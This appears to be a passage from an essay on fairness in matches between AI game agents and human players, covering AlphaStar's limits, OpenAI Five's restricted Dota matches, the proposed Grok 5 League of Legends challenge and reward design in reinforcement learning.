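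The choice of human standard also matters, because a limit based on good players is looser than one based on average players. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that the agent never reached speeds the team considered statistically too high "compared to good players". He also mentioned further limits over longer periods, but the published paper doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't check them.

### TLO's approval

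DeepMind relied on expert judgement to settle such questions. Vinyals and colleagues report that TLO, a professional player, approved AlphaStar's interface and limits, and their paper includes his statement.

He wrote that he had advised the team to help ensure that AlphaStar had no unfair advantages. He found the limited agent very different from the one in the first matches, better than people in some respects and worse in others. Playing it felt like a real game of StarCraft because it didn't upset the balance with unrealistic abilities. DeepMind's argument is also about preserving that balance.

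TLO was well placed to judge because he had played the agent before and after the change. But he was also on the team and a co-author of the paper, which discloses this next to his statement, so he was approving limits he had helped to design. His standard was also fairly lenient. He said that AlphaStar's control was not at a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve", and a person could in theory make every click in a ten-minute game perfectly, though nobody does.

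The players who met AlphaStar on Battle.net could have given more independent evidence, because they didn't know which opponents were machines. DeepMind could have asked them after each game whether their opponent had seemed unfair, but Vinyals and colleagues report no such survey.

### Seven ways in which people and machines differ

Canaan and colleagues start from the common view in sport that a contest is unfair if one side gets a substantial advantage from something that shouldn't affect the game. Which advantages are unfair therefore depends on the game. Chess would be unfair if players got extra pieces for lifting heavier weights, but strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting.

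They list seven dimensions on which a person and a machine can differ. The table adds examples from the agents in StarCraft and Dota.

| Dimension | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | Both agents received lists of data instead of a picture |
| Output | Available actions, speed, precision and communication | Both agents gave orders without a mouse or keyboard |
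| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | Vinyals estimated that AlphaStar had played for about 200 years |
| Knowledge | Information compiled by others | AlphaStar learned from 971,000 human games |
| Compute | Computing power or energy | AlphaStar needed one consumer graphics card to play, but each agent in its league trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days |
| Psychological | Fear, stress and fatigue | Neither agent got tired or nervous |
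| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | A person can guess that a dragon is dangerous |

Contests between people usually regulate only the first two dimensions. Sports have weight divisions and ban certain drugs, but players may practise more than their rivals, know more about the game or stay calmer under pressure. Canaan and colleagues observe that people praise a human player for these advantages but may call them unfair in a machine. AlphaStar's speed and camera limits fall within the two dimensions that sports already regulate, so they are easier to defend than a limit on its training would be.

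An agent that has played continuously for 200 years has about 1.75 million hours of experience, about 24 times the 73,000 hours a person would reach by practising ten hours a day for 20 years. This doesn't make a match unfair if the question is who plays better now, but it matters a great deal if someone claims that the agent learns as well as a person does.

Knowledge of a particular opponent can be unfair in either direction. Before Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its IBM team prepared openings they expected to face against him, and Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see the machine's earlier games. None of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match. People can also learn a machine's habits if they get the chance. When OpenAI opened its Dota agent to the public for four days, one team beat it ten games in a row.

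Canaan and colleagues also consider what would happen if someone tried to remove every advantage. A human player might ask for the machine's opening tables, then for spare boards to try out moves on, and finally for the program itself, which would leave two copies of it playing each other. Or the organisers might ban the machine's tables, then its search, then every other technique that looks like mere calculation, until no victory by a machine could count. They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

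That conclusion is sound, but few developers need complete fairness. Canaan and colleagues accept that results from imperfect contests still have value, and note that researchers often follow a first success with a version that relies less on the machine's advantages. DeepMind did this when it added the camera and tightened the cap. Canaan and colleagues' definition of fairness requires equality only in what shouldn't affect the game, so most of the seven dimensions are irrelevant to many disputes.

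### Should agents have to play from the screen?

Some critics wanted agents to see what players see, the pixels on a screen. An article in the magazine Motherboard, which Canaan and colleagues discuss, called OpenAI Five's advantages "basically cheating". It compared the agent to a whole team with programmable mice and telepathy, and noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using such mice. It suggested that the agent learn directly from the game's visuals.

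An agent that played from pixels would have to find information that it could otherwise receive as a list, but it still would not see as a person does. It could measure on the screen whether an enemy is within range of a spell far more accurately than a player can by eye. It could also read the whole image, while the human retina has a blind spot and sees less detail away from the centre. However, a person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid, and an agent that starts from pixels has to learn all this.

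Canaan and colleagues object mainly that a strict rule requiring agents to see the game as humans do would have held back research on everything else. At the extreme, nobody could make meaningful progress in video games until computer vision was essentially solved, and recognising patterns of pixels isn't what makes expert play interesting. The same reasoning could lead to a demand that agents use a robot arm on a real keyboard. Canaan and colleagues recommend accepting results from simpler inputs first and then trying to repeat them with harder ones.

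The practical objection to making agents play from images has weakened since 2019. Lee and colleagues' vision-based racing agent beat strong human results using a small camera image, though its critic used exact data in training. The cost that led OpenAI to avoid images may still be a good reason for a particular project to use exact data, but developers can no longer say that playing from images is impossible.

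### OpenAI Five's match conditions

OpenAI Five's contests also limited both teams to 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. A team can pick five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, compared with about 168 million from the full set. The limit affected the teams unequally because the agent had trained for these heroes, while professionals had spent years learning the whole game and could not use what they knew about the other 100.

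The organisers also excluded four items and power-ups that let a player control several units for a time. Berner and colleagues explain that they wanted to avoid the technical work of teaching the agent to do this. In the matches as played, the exclusion protected the agent by denying human players an option it could not have used. But it may also have made the agent weaker than it could have been. Machines are good at controlling many units at once, so a later agent might have gained more from these items than people did.

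In OpenAI's earlier matches, each player had a personal, invulnerable courier, a creature that carries items from the base, while the normal game gave each team one shared courier that enemies could kill. Canaan and colleagues report that criticism from players led OpenAI to drop this rule and most of its other restrictions before the 2018 world championship, though it kept the small hero pool.

OpenAI Five also had help that wasn't part of the match rules. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which its heroes bought items and learned abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and what the courier did. Human players had to make these choices while playing. Vinyals and colleagues cite OpenAI Five's scripts, reduced hero pool and lack of a camera to distinguish it from AlphaStar. These differences are real, although Vinyals and colleagues were promoting AlphaStar as a rival system.

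OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2, and people had scripted some of its decisions in advance. The scripts may not have made the agent stronger. Berner and colleagues think it could have played better if it had learned these decisions for itself, and say that they reached superhuman performance before replacing the scripts. But the scripts saved the agent from having to learn part of the game, so its victories are weaker evidence that it had mastered the whole game.

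### The Grok 5 challenge

More recently, Elon Musk tried to settle the question of fairness before a match. On 25 November 2025 Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that its next model, Grok 5, would try to beat the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-a-side game from Riot Games similar to Dota 2. According to *Could Grok, Elon Musk's AI, beat T1 in 2026?* (Jack J, 2025), Musk set two conditions. Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no more detail than a person with 20/20 vision would see, and it could not react or click faster than a human.

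T1, the reigning world champions, replied that they were ready. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reported that their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, explained on a Korean television programme why he wanted the limits. He said the match would lose its meaning if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds, so both sides should have the same reaction speed so that judgement and positioning would decide the match. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, appeared with him and warned that an unrestricted Grok would be extremely dangerous for Faker.

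Musk's conditions are stricter than AlphaStar's, but they leave much unspecified. A person has 20/20 vision only near the centre of gaze, so a camera that shows the whole screen that sharply would let Grok see more at any moment than a player can. The conditions limit click rate but not accuracy. They also don't specify whether the limit applies to averages or bursts, which was the problem with AlphaStar's first cap, or whether the five players that Grok controls could share information instantly. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes the limit as the speed of a professional player, while Jack J's wording is "no faster than human", so the standard of comparison is also unclear.

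Whether an agent's prior experience with a game makes a match unfair is also unsettled. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports Musk's claim that the model could learn any game from its instructions and some trial and error. But PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* relays a Business Insider report, based on unnamed sources, that xAI had a team dedicated to teaching Grok to play League of Legends. The result of a match would mean something quite different depending on whether Grok had that dedicated training.

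The match does not appear to have taken place. International Business Times reported in April 2026 that nobody had confirmed a date. Imperatrice's *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (2026) reported that on 1 December Tesla and SpaceX, two of Musk's other companies, gave a live demonstration of a related system called Groktimus, but it played the action game Diablo IV. According to kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus*, the system watches live video of the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, without access to the game's internal data. The demonstration shows that an agent can now play a fast game through roughly the same interface as a person, but it did not test Musk's conditions because Groktimus wasn't playing against a professional team.

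### What to achieve and how to achieve it

One objection to restricting an agent draws on a well-known rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which says that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. In their chess example, a program should be rewarded only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

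A restriction breaks this rule if it would lower an agent's reward for using a better way to win that the agent has discovered and no person has tried.

| Restriction | Does a new way of winning lose reward? | Does it prescribe a method? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay | No | No |
| Action cap | No | No |
| Collision penalty | Only if it involves contact | Partly |
| Reward for human build orders | Yes, when the reward is active | Yes, in training |
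| Lane assignments | Yes, while they last | Yes, early in training games |

A delay or a cap makes some strategies impossible or less effective. The agent may use any strategy that remains, but the limits influence its choice. In *Footsies*, a longer delay made agents attack where they had previously waited. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted AlphaStar to recognise when it couldn't control its units perfectly, move them away and come back later, and he credited the limits with making its skills possible. A developer who kept adjusting a cap until the agent played attractively would be indirectly prescribing a method.

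The collision penalty is harder to classify. Stewards punish drivers who cause crashes, so avoiding such crashes is part of winning a race, and a penalty for them helps define the agent's goal. But Sophy also lost reward for contact that wasn't its fault, because its developers could not assign blame reliably. That part of the penalty discouraged legitimate racing as well as fouls, so it partly dictated how the agent should drive.

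DeepMind's reward for copying human build orders prescribes a method of play. Like the reward for controlling the centre in Sutton and Barto's chess example, it could reward the agent for a familiar opening in a game the agent went on to lose. DeepMind reduced this risk by using these rewards only part of the time. The human prior's penalty for departing from human play, however, applied throughout reinforcement learning.

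OpenAI's lane assignments worked in a similar way. Dota's map has three main paths between the bases, called lanes. At the start of each training game, the system randomly assigned every hero to one or more lanes and penalised it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. Because the assignments were random, they didn't favour any particular plan, but they made the agent try arrangements it might otherwise have abandoned too early.

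In the two clearest cases, DeepMind and OpenAI prescribed a method to help their agents explore, not to make matches fair, and removed the requirement before the agents played people. OpenAI Five's scripted purchases were more restrictive than either, because the script prevented the agent from trying other choices instead of only making them less rewarding. OpenAI Five therefore could not have found a better order for buying its items, however many games it played.
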